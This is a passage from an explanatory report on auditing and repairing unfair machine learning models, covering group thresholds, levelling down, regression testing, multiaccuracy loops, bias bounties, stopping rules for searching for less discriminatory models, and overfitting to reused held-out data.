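With standard settings, the network fitted practically every training picture, so the new objective, like reweighting, had almost no error left to act on. The network still failed on new pictures from the rarest group. Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, was then applied as a penalty on large internal weights, 1,000 times stronger than usual. The network could no longer fit every training picture, so it mattered which groups the objective favoured.

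The same penalty did not help on a language task, but stopping training early did. With early stopping, worst-group training reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training also stopped early, though its average accuracy was 1.4 points lower. A team that tries worst-group training therefore has to tune the regularisation too, and check the result on held-out examples from each group.

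### Adversarial training for robustness

Adversarial training has a similar name to the adversary method but a different purpose. It prepares a model for altered inputs, and nobody has to guess a trait. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

minimise over θ: the average of max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, y for the correct label, and x + δ for the altered input from a worst-case perturbation test. For each picture, a program changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, resets any pixel that has passed the allowed limit to that limit, and repeats this several times. The model then trains on the altered picture with the original label. The method is slow because the model keeps changing, so the program has to search for new alterations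 at every training step.

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to sort small photographs into ten categories was right 46% of the time against their strongest attack. By 2024, the most robust model on a public leaderboard for this task reached 75%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the same one. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points.

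Adversarial training needs no protected traits, but a team still needs them to check whether the loss of accuracy falls mainly on one group.

### The knowledge-tracing audit

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested two of these repairs on knowledge-tracing models, which predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Learning software uses these predictions to choose what each student practises. They trained four types of model on two datasets. Eedi contains 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions, and OULAD contains about 167,000 assessments by students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university.

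They measured disparity by plotting each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cut-off and taking the area between the two curves. The area is zero if the curves are identical. Without repair, the area was 0.018 to 0.023 between poorer and other pupils on Eedi, and 0.015 to 0.019 between women and men on OULAD.

Reweighting and an adversary at full strength (λ = 1) changed the disparity by at most 0.0015 in 15 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and repair. The table shows the disparity between women and men on OULAD for different strengths of the adversary, with the AUC for predicting students' answers in brackets:

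| Strength of the adversary | DKT | DKVMN | SAKT | AKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.841) | 0.015 (0.839) | 0.019 (0.839) |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.014 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.020 (0.839) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.015 (0.838) | 0.017 (0.839) |
| λ = 1 | 0.018 (0.838) | 0.018 (0.839) | 0.017 (0.837) | 0.004 (0.711) |

The weaker settings changed the disparity by no more than about 0.002, which is within the variation from retraining the same model. The one apparent success, AKT at full strength, lowered the disparity but also cut the AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. The fall in disparity was not statistically significant, because such an inaccurate model gives noisy results.

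At full strength, the adversary could predict students' groups no better than chance, so the adversarial training worked as designed. The repairs may have failed because they had the wrong target. The adversary predicted group membership from the models' internal features without information on whether students had answered correctly, and reweighting weakens the link between group and label. Neither method directly requires a model to predict both groups' answers equally well, which is what the area between the curves measures. Dang and colleagues suspect that the remaining disparity comes from noisier labels or less data for some groups, which neither method can repair.

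Changing the model itself had more effect. AKT was the most accurate model on Eedi and also had the largest disparity. Removing AKT's estimates of question difficulty reduced the disparity from 0.023 to 0.018, the same as for the other models, but also reduced the AUC from 0.807 to 0.766. A school would have to decide whether a smaller gap is worth poorer predictions overall. Before adopting any specialised repair, it should tune an ordinary model carefully, since ordinary models often matched specialised ones in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues.

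### Group-specific thresholds

An organisation that buys its scores from a vendor usually cannot retrain the model, but it can choose the cut-off. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose a separate cut-off for each group. The organisation needs a sample of people with known scores, outcomes and groups. It calculates each group's true positive rate and false positive rate at every cut-off, then looks for the pair of cut-offs that makes the chosen rates equal with the fewest errors.

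Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 60. At that cut-off, it approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 65% of those in group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 54 might raise the 65% to 80%. The lender would then also approve more people in group B who would not repay, so the two groups' false positive rates may still differ.

Equalised odds requires both the true and false positive rates to match across groups, which may be impossible with one cut-off per group. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 10%, the score can identify 80% of good borrowers in group A but at most 60% in group B. Changing the cut-off can't make the score more informative about group B, so the lender can match the groups only by making worse decisions about group A, for example by choosing at random between two cut-offs for some of its members. Hardt and colleagues prove that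 the group for which the score works worst limits the best achievable result. They consider this an advantage because the lender now bears the cost of poor predictions and has a reason to collect better data.

The lender must know each applicant's group to apply the right cut-off. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) offers a version that estimates the probability of group membership from other features, but its success depends on how accurate the estimates are.

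Separate cut-offs are also legally risky, because two people with the same score can receive different decisions because of a protected trait. Anti-discrimination law often forbids this even when it is meant to help a disadvantaged group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly bars different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race and sex. Its rules also generally stop lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as mortgage lending. As a result, many lenders lack the data they would need to set separate cut-offs by race. In the European Union, data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health.

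A repair that uses the trait only in training applies the same rule to every applicant, which avoids the most obvious problem. A claimant could still argue that the developer chose the rule because of race or sex, so the repair's legality is less settled.

### Thresholds in eight evaluations

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one threshold tool to models for eight tasks, including predicting reoffending, loan defaults and success in the bar exam. The tool chose cut-offs meant to equalise selection rates. The result depended largely on how big the gap was to begin with:

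| Gap before the repair | Combinations of model and dataset | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The five failures among the large gaps came from the way Narla measured the gap or fitted the cut-offs. Four were on COMPAS and a census dataset, where the gap was the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, however small the groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a few decisions could determine the result. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in all four cases.

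The fifth failure involved a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which predicted students' grades. The tool had chosen the cut-offs on the model's training examples, which the model fitted perfectly, so the scores looked far more reliable than they would be for new students. These cut-offs widened the gap from 24 to 36 points, whereas choosing them on held-out data reduced it to less than 1 point.

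The harm to nearly fair models is less certain, because the three increases were 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points and all four cases came from two sets of loan records. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data, so counting those data once leaves 6 successes out of 11 or 7 out of 12 among the large gaps, depending on which version is kept. The study is too small to establish 5 or 20 points as general limits, but it gives a team good reason to measure the gap before applying a repair and to fit the cut-offs on held-out data.

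### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. If the better-off group loses and nobody gains, the result is called levelling down. Philosophers have long used it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, and any repair that rewards a smaller gap risks causing it in practice. For example, the settlement over Meta's advertising system set metrics that the company could satisfy by levelling down, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).

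Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's experiment with an adversary illustrates the problem. Their model predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000:

| Measure | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| People predicted to be high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The gap in missed cases fell from 8.2 to 1.1 points, mainly because the repaired model missed 222 more high-earning men. It correctly identified only two more high-earning women, so by this measure the repair levelled down. The selection rate, however, rose for women and fell for men. Almost none of the additional women selected were high earners, so whether they benefited would depend on what a positive prediction led to. They might benefit from a place on a training course, but not from a loan they could not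 repay.

One of Narla's results shows that a fairness ratio can improve while every group is worse off. Before the repair, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was close to 1, because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall. Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. The tool had also switched to a different accuracy measure when choosing the cut-offs, so the fairness requirement may not account for the whole increase.

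A team can rule out levelling down by requiring a minimum outcome for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining such a baseline with equality between groups. If the baseline is what the group would receive without the repair, a model that closes the gap only by harming the better-off group fails this requirement.

### Bias mitigation as a zero-sum game

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, examined who gains and loses from eight repair methods, including reweighting, training against an adversary and adjusting predictions. They tested the methods on 44 tasks, using five datasets and four types of model. In 32 of the tasks, they compared two groups defined by a single trait, such as men and women. Each task had a favourable prediction, such as good credit, and the privileged group was the one that models tended to favour.

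Across the eight methods and 32 tasks, the privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of cases and rose in 7%, while the other group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. True positive rates followed a similar pattern. Earlier studies of image and language models had mostly found levelling down instead. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work's explanation that image models can fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness requirement but then do worse on new data for every group. They suggest that repairs to models of tabular data, such as census or credit records, may carry over better to new data.

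They call the pattern a zero-sum game, but the gains and losses did not balance exactly. On average, the adversary lowered the privileged group's selection rate by 2.6 points and raised the other group's by only 0.6. Adjusting predictions to equalise error rates lowered the privileged group's rate by 2.4 points and raised the other group's by 4.4. The choice of repair therefore affects how much one group's rate falls for each point the other's rises.

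As a remedy, they propose applying a repair only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. They tested this with MirrorFair, a method that combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on a counterfactual version. The privileged group had a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks than when MirrorFair was applied to everyone, while the unprivileged group's results were almost unchanged. Accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks. However, the gap in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one, because the privileged group kept its advantage.

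The remedy works best when favourable decisions are not scarce, because it raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 for MirrorFair applied to everybody. A bank with money to spare could approve the extra loans, but an employer with ten vacancies would have to reject someone else for each extra person selected. The system must also know each person's group and apply different rules to each group, which creates the same legal difficulty as separate cut-offs.

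## Running the next round: re-testing, side effects of repairs and when to stop

Amsterdam's re-test did not detect that reweighting Smart Check had left parents relatively worse off. A re-test therefore has to cover more than the failure the team set out to repair. Software engineers have the same problem with regressions, where a new version gets worse at something that used to work. They check for these by running a regression suite, a growing collection of tests, on every new version.

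For a machine learning model, the suite starts with the failures from earlier audits, such as matched résumés that got different answers, damaged photographs the model misread, and subgroups with high error rates. Each entry records the input, the correct output (or the rule the output must obey), the groups affected and the version that failed. The team also adds cases the model got right, because a repair can break those too.

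The team has to keep these cases out of training, or the next model may learn the answers and still fail on similar inputs. Even then, the team can't use the pass rate to estimate how often the model fails in normal use. For that, it needs fresh labelled examples from the current population. Recorded answers may also become wrong over time, for example when a welfare rule changes.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

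Average accuracy can rise while a group loses. Suppose a team runs the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 people from each of two groups:

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 780 | 730 |
| Only the new version right | 100 | 50 |
| Only the old version right | 20 | 70 |
| Both versions wrong | 100 | 150 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. Group A's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but group B's falls from 80% to 78%. McNemar's test statistic for group B is 3.0, below the usual threshold of 3.84, so the drop could be due to chance. The team should test the update on more people from group B before releasing it.

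Engineers call the cases in the third row negative flips. They matter even when a group gains on average, because the old model treated each of these people correctly and the new one does not. Buselli (2025), in *No Metric Is an Island*, uses the term "unfair regression" for an update that turns a larger share of previously correct decisions into errors for one group than for another. In the example, the shares are 2.5% and 8.75%.

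To see whether this happens with real data, Buselli trained simple classifiers on small samples from four datasets and then retrained them on more data. A second kind of update included a repair that penalised new errors in one group and chose settings with a small difference between groups. The table gives the results for the linear models:

| Dataset | Accuracy, old model | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, repaired update | Difference in broken decisions, ordinary | Difference, repaired |
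|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 69% | 74% | 73% | 12 points | 8 points |
| Heart arrhythmia | 67% | 74% | 75% | 14 points | 9 points |
| COMPAS | 57% | 74% | 64% | 13 points | 5 points |
| Adult (census) | 76% | 81% | 78% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |

The repair reduced accuracy only slightly on two datasets, but on COMPAS it lost 10 of the 17 points that the ordinary update had gained. The differences call for some caution. Buselli ignored their direction, so chance alone produces a number above zero, especially on a dataset as small as the arrhythmia one, with 452 patients. The measure also leaves out the errors that an update corrects, so it cannot show whether a group was worse off overall. The updates were also unusually large. On COMPAS, the old model had 231 training examples and the new one had 3,240.

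Retraining a model can flip some of its decisions even if nobody changes the data or the method, because training usually involves random choices. A team can retrain the old version several times and count how many decisions change. If the repaired model changes about as many, the flips are weak evidence of what the repair did.

The team then releases the new version, does another round or withdraws the model. It should write down the conditions for each before seeing the results. It might release only if the target disparity has fallen by more than chance would explain, no group's error rate has risen by more than a stated limit and the regression suite shows no serious new failure. Another round makes sense if the team can identify the cause of a remaining failure and has fresh test data. If people are being harmed in the meantime, the team should first return to the previous version or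 to the process the model replaced. That process needs testing too. Amsterdam, for example, went back to caseworkers who had biases of their own.

### Repairs that move the problem

A model that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues showed this with pictures of city cars and country cars, and called it the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. In the training pictures, the background usually indicated the type of car, and so did a second object, such as a road sign or a cow. Repairs that made the models rely less on one clue tended to make them rely more on the other.

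The digit experiment by Schrouff and colleagues had a similar result, as balancing the colour of the noise did not address the green cross. Tests of only the repaired clue would indicate success in both cases. The team also has to vary the clues it did not repair, one at a time and in combination.

Buselli reviews several studies, most of them from the early 2020s, that link adversarial training to larger differences in accuracy and robustness between classes of picture. A likely reason is that the model has to leave a margin around every training example, which is hardest for classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs. The classes were mostly kinds of object, so the results don't show how adversarial training affects groups of people. Buselli also cites a study of text classifiers in which methods with guaranteed robustness improved fairness.

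### Algorithms that alternate auditing and repair

Some algorithms run the whole cycle automatically. An early one comes from Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, who wanted to correct a finished model without access to its inner workings. Their loop has three steps:

1. An auditing program receives fresh labelled examples and learns to predict the model's errors from the inputs. It looks at everyone together, and then separately at those whom the original model classed as positive and as negative.
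2. If it finds no pattern of error larger than a set tolerance, α, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm lowers the predictions that the program expects to be too high, raises those it expects to be too low, and goes back to step 1.

The result is a multiaccurate model, one whose predictions are right on average in every group that the auditing program can identify. Formally, for each test c in a chosen collection,

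average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α

Here f(x) is the prediction and y(x) the correct answer. If c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the left-hand side is the group's share of the population multiplied by its average error. With α at 0.01, predictions for a group that makes up 10% of the population can be off by 10 percentage points on average, and a group that makes up 1% has no protection.

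A simplified version of the loop shows why it must end. Suppose the predictions for a group are too low by d on average, and the group's share of the population is s. Adding d to each of them lowers the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − y(x))², by s × d². If the algorithm corrects only groups with a share of at least 5% and an average error of at least 10 points, each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.05 × 0.10², or 0.0005. A model that predicts 50% for everyone starts with a mean squared error of 0.25, which cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 500 corrections. Kim and colleagues use a different measure of loss, but their proof works the same way. Their limit on the number of rounds is proportional to the starting loss divided by α², so halving the tolerance α quadruples the limit.

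Researchers tested the loop on a network that classified faces as male or female. In the first test, 79% of the photographs showed men. The auditing program had no race labels, yet after seven rounds the error rate for Black women had fallen from 20.4% to 8.2%. For all women it fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, while for men it rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Per 1,000 photographs, that is about 25 fewer errors on women and 20 more on men. These rates imply that overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.9%, although the study's table gives 4.1%. Retraining the last two layers of the network lowered the error rate for women as much and raised the rate for men only to 1.9%, but it requires access to the model.

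On a second, more balanced collection, one round exposed the next problem. The first audit flagged mainly women, with both lighter and darker skin. After one correction, the second audit more specifically flagged dark-skinned women, whose error rate eventually fell from 39.8% to 12.5%.

Kim and colleagues also prove what they call a "do-no-harm" guarantee. For a group that the auditing program checks, the final error rate is at most three times the original rate plus a small allowance. This protection is weak, because with an allowance of 4 points, a group's error rate could rise from 10% to 34%. They describe the limit as very pessimistic and did not expect any increase, but the error rate for men rose in their first test.

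Multiaccuracy also lets errors within a group cancel out. Suppose a model gives half of a group a score of 20% and the other half 60%, while the true rate is 40% in both halves. The average is correct, but every score is wrong. Multicalibration is stricter and requires that, within each group, people with a given score have the outcome at about that rate. The loop is similar, except that the program looks for a combination of group and score range with a systematic error. In the example, it would raise the 20% scores and lower the 60% ones. The number of corrections is again limited, by the same squared-error argument.

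Neither requirement makes error rates equal across groups. Both also treat the labels as correct, so a loop trained on Amsterdam's records would have moved the model's predictions closer to past investigators' judgements.

### Accepting a repair from an outsider

People can do the auditing instead of a program. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) describes a bounty in which each entrant submits a rule that defines a group and a model that does better on that group than the existing one. Requiring a better model excludes groups on which no model can do well, such as people whose faces are covered.

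The organiser tests both on held-out data and multiplies the group's share of the population by the reduction in its error rate. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and the current model is wrong for 30% of the group while the entrant's model is wrong for 18%. The product is 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012. The organiser accepts a submission if the product is at least three quarters of a chosen target, ε. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is 0.0075, so this submission passes.

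The update needs no retraining. The new system uses the entrant's model for members of the group and the old model for everyone else, so overall error falls by the same 1.2 percentage points. If the held-out data are large enough for the guarantee to hold, every accepted submission lowers the true overall error by at least ε/2, here half a percentage point. A model that starts with a 10% error rate can therefore be updated at most 20 times. An organiser who pays in proportion to the improvement also knows the largest possible bill in advance.

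Groups can overlap, so a later update may undo an earlier one. Suppose the system already has a repair for women, and an entrant submits a model for people over 50. The new model cuts the error rate for people over 50 from 20% to 12%, but only because the rate for men over 50 falls from 30% to 6%. For women over 50, it rises from 10% to 18%. If a quarter of women are over 50, the error rate for all women rises by 2 percentage points.

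Globus-Harris and colleagues deal with this by retesting every earlier version on every group from an accepted submission. If an earlier version outperforms the current one for women by enough to pass the acceptance test, the system returns women to that version, while older men keep the new model. The check works like a regression suite that also repairs the failures it finds. Its tolerance is again ε divided by the group's share of the population, so with ε at 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of the population could lose up to 50 percentage points without triggering a repair.

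The guarantee also needs a lot of data. The number of held-out examples must be at least

n = 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where U is the largest number of submissions and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of failure and ε at 0.01, this comes to about 689 million examples. Adding random noise to the test results could cut this roughly tenfold. Globus-Harris and colleagues write that a relatively small held-out set is enough for a very long bounty. They are right that the number of submissions hardly matters, since going from 1,000 to a million requires only 65% more data. The precision matters far more. With ε at 0.05, the requirement falls to 5.5 million, but then a group that makes up 10% of the population needs an improvement of almost 40 points to pass. An organiser with less data can still run the procedure, only without the guarantee.

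The framework aims for the lowest possible error in each group, so a gap between groups may remain or grow. It also cannot find failures that don't appear in the held-out data, for example because the data include few members of a group or lack the features that would predict its outcomes well. If a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, that group is a good candidate for new data collection. If entrants define groups by race or sex, the system applies different models to people of different races or sexes, which carries the same legal risk as separate cut-offs.

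### The Fair Game proposal

The loops above assume one population and one fixed goal. Basu and Das (2025), in *The Fair Game*, propose a loop that allows both to change. Their example is a recruitment model that a multinational company uses for years, while the labour market shifts and countries revise their rules on discrimination. An auditing algorithm repeatedly estimates the model's bias, and a second algorithm uses the estimates to adjust the model. The second algorithm would learn by trying actions and favouring those that lead to better results over time (reinforcement learning). To change the fairness goal, an organisation would change only the auditing algorithm.

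Basu and Das define success as a low average estimated bias over the whole period. As written, this objective leaves out accuracy, so a system that rejected every applicant would score perfectly on equal selection rates. Elsewhere in the article, they suggest that the model should also minimise prediction errors. An average can also hide a bad period. A gap of 24 points in one month and none in the other eleven averages only 2 points over the year.

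The article contains no experiments and leaves the main components as open problems. Nobody has yet built an auditing algorithm that stays accurate with few queries while the data, the model and the metric all change. Nor has anyone built one that a company cannot mislead by altering its model between audits. Nobody knows whether the two algorithms would settle or keep reacting to each other, either. Basu and Das conjecture that the algorithms would settle if the fairness metric stayed fixed. If the metric changes, they expect the answer to depend on how it changes, because fairness metrics often conflict.

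### Many models with the same accuracy

A team may be able to reduce a disparity without any special repair, simply by training more models. Two models can make the same number of errors but make them about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 25 of each would repay. Each of two models makes ten errors:

| Model | Errors about men | Errors about women | Men approved | Women approved |
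|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 wrongly approved | 5 wrongly rejected | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 3 wrongly approved, 2 wrongly rejected | 2 wrongly approved, 3 wrongly rejected | 52% | 48% |

Both models are 90% accurate, but the gap in approval rates is 20 points for the first and 4 for the second. A developer who compares only accuracy has no reason to prefer the second.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, and that developers can usually find one with some effort. Developers already try many features and settings to improve accuracy, so they could record each candidate's disparity as they go. Finding the model with the smallest disparity is much harder, and a large reduction may be impossible. For example, a model that makes two errors per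 100 people has few errors to redistribute. Developers also cannot know in advance which changes will help most.

### When to stop retraining

Another model might always be slightly better, so a developer needs a reason to stop. In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit may also dispute whether a firm looked hard enough for a less discriminatory alternative. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule for firms that keep retraining with different random choices. The firm sets a threshold by dividing the cost of training one more model by the value it places on a one-point reduction in disparity. It stops once the expected reduction from another model is almost certainly below that threshold.

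The expected gain is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. Neither number is known, so the rule uses an upper limit for each. The improvement cannot exceed the current best gap, because the gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, where t is at least 2, the limit on the chance is

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the accepted risk that the limit is ever wrong during the search. With δ at 5% and a best gap that stays at 10 points, the rule gives:

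| Models trained | Limit on the chance of a better model | Limit on the expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11.3% | 1.1 points |
| 200 | 4.1% | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1 points |

These limits are conservative. Before anyone looks at the results, the 61st model has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far, if no two models tie. The limit is much higher because it allows for an unlucky run of models and remains valid no matter when the firm stops.

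This caution can be expensive. Suppose a model costs $1,000 to train and the firm values each point of reduction in the gap at $10,000, so the threshold is 0.1 points. If the smallest gap found so far is 10 points, the rule ends the search after about 985 models. The firm would have spent about $985,000, although removing the whole gap was worth only $100,000. If the firm can justify assuming that models become rarer as their gaps get smaller, the limit on the improvement halves and the search ends after about 450 models.

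Hays and colleagues tested the rule on census, employment and mortgage records, using three common types of model. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models per sample. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, the expected gain from training one more was only hundredths of a percentage point in every combination, and in several it was very small after fewer than ten. The researchers could calculate this gain because they had trained thousands of models. A firm following the rule knows only the limit, so it trains more models, typically tens more in these tests, and a larger number for logistic regression and for the mortgage data.

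Each of their models cost about $0.00004 to train, so even 985 would have cost about 4 cents. Commercial lenders may have millions of records and thousands of features, which makes each model more expensive to train. Models trained on larger datasets also tend to differ less from one another, so retraining may help less. Hays and colleagues therefore present 60 as an illustration, and a lender should not adopt it as a standard.

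The guarantee assumes that the firm draws every model independently from the same training procedure, without using earlier results to choose the next settings, and that every candidate meets the business need, for example by reaching a minimum accuracy. Because the firm measures disparity on a limited sample, the lowest measured gap tends to be lower than that model's true gap. The rule also assumes that this understatement does not shrink as the search continues.

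The stopping rule applies only to further retraining with the same procedure. A lender that has reached the stopping point may still find a less discriminatory model by adding a feature, changing what the model predicts or collecting better data on the group that fares worst.

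## Overfitting to the test data by using it repeatedly

A lender that stops retraining under the rule of Hays and colleagues still has to check whether the small gap it measured for its chosen model is due to a fairer model or to chance in who was sampled.

Suppose a team trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates, and measures each gap with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points. On average, the lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard errors below the mean. The model that looks best will therefore have a measured gap of about zero, but a gap of 5 points among new applicants. This selection bias arises even when the team acts honestly. It grows slowly with the number of models, since the lowest of ten draws lies about 1.5 standard errors below the mean and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2.

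Searching still helps if the models' true gaps differ. Suppose the true gaps average 10 points with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as that of the measurement error. The lowest of 100 measured gaps will be about 2.9 points, but that model's true gap will average about 6.5, so half of the apparent improvement over the 10-point average is real.

The illusion is smaller when the team tests every model on the same people, because the errors in the measured gaps are then correlated. If the sample happens to include unusually well-qualified women, the measured gap is too low for all the models, so none gains an advantage. Chance affects the choice only through the people on whom the models disagree. If the errors in the first example had a correlation of 0.75, the random spread between models would halve, and the lowest measured gap would be about 2.5 points instead of zero.

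Small groups have the opposite effect. Cutting a group to a quarter of its size roughly doubles the standard error, which would bring the lowest measured gap back to about zero even with that correlation.

### When each result guides the next model

Selection bias gets worse with adaptive reuse, which means choosing the next model based on earlier results on the same held-out data. Blum and Hardt (2015) studied this problem in *The Ladder*, focusing on prediction competitions such as those run by Kaggle. Competitors submit predictions, see their score on a public leaderboard and try again. Kaggle calculates the public scores from one part of the hidden labels and uses the rest for the final ranking.

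Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that scored better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each example. Each of these submissions matches the hidden labels slightly more often than not, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, the expected results are roughly:

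| Random submissions | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 52.3% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 64% | 50% |

Picking the best of 1,600 submissions inflates the score by less than 3 points, while one adaptive step inflates it by 14.

Honest analysts can overfit to held-out data by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 features that were random numbers unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both datasets, then combined 500 of them into a model. The model was right on more than 63% of the held-out examples but only 50% of new ones. A fairness team makes the same mistake if it tries changes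 one at a time, keeps those that narrow the gap between groups on the held-out data, and then tests the combined model on the same data.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that reveals less. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate its error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the best reported error rate by more than η, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
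3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Suppose η is 1 point and the best reported error rate is 20%. A model with an error rate of 19.4% gets the answer "20%", and one with 18.7% gets "19%", so competitors can no longer exploit tiny fluctuations. The best score can improve only about 100 times, which limits the number of different sequences of answers a competitor could receive. Blum and Hardt can therefore apply ordinary statistics to every model that those answers might lead to.

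They prove that, after k submissions scored on n examples, the difference between the best reported error rate and the true best is very probably at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the difference can grow much faster with the number of submissions k, in proportion to √(k/n). However, the guarantee is loose at practical sizes. With 1,000 submissions, 10,000 examples and the most favourable step size, the full formula allows an error of about 16 points at 95% confidence. A million examples would reduce this to about 3.5 points. In simulations of the attack, a version that sets its own step size showed only a small bias, much smaller than the formula allows.

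Later attacks did more damage. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated a competition with 120 people, about 40 of them in the leaderboard data, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. The attacker submitted a model for each feature and kept the last feature to set a new best score, then repeated the process by adding each remaining feature to those already kept. After ten passes, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the Ladder reported a squared error of about 0.4 for a model whose true error was about 1, no better than predicting the average for everyone. A protected group of 40 people would be just as easy to overfit.

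The majority-vote attack soon stalls against the Ladder because random answers stop beating the best score so far. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows how an attacker who already knows the labels of some easy examples can avoid this. The attacker gets those examples wrong at first and corrects a few with each submission, while answering the rest at random. The score keeps improving, so the Ladder keeps reporting new scores, which show how well the random answers did.

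Hardt's "Shaky Ladder" adds random noise to both the comparison and the reported score. It lowers the guaranteed error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a drop from 4.6 to 2.5 points for 10,000 examples. In simulations of the majority-vote attack, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the bias. That standard deviation is 3 points for 10,000 people but 15 points for a group of 400, which is enough to hide the effect of most repairs.

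### The reusable holdout

The Ladder tracks only the best model. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, answers questions about any average, such as a model's accuracy or the share of women it selects. The team can study the training data freely but reaches the held-out data only through a program, which takes these steps:

1. It calculates the requested average on the training data and on the held-out data.
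2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training figure. The team learns only that this figure holds up.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Questions that reveal no overfitting don't count toward the limit, so the team can ask very many of them. In the simulation with random features, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy, although its answers could be wrong by up to the threshold of 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 features weakly informative, the analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

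Those simulations used less noise and less data than the proof requires. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, a maximum error of 5 points and a 5% risk of failure, the published condition requires about 69 million held-out examples. To check a gap between groups, a team would have to ask about each group's rate separately, and the requirement would then apply to the number of examples in each group.

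### Choosing the fairest of many models

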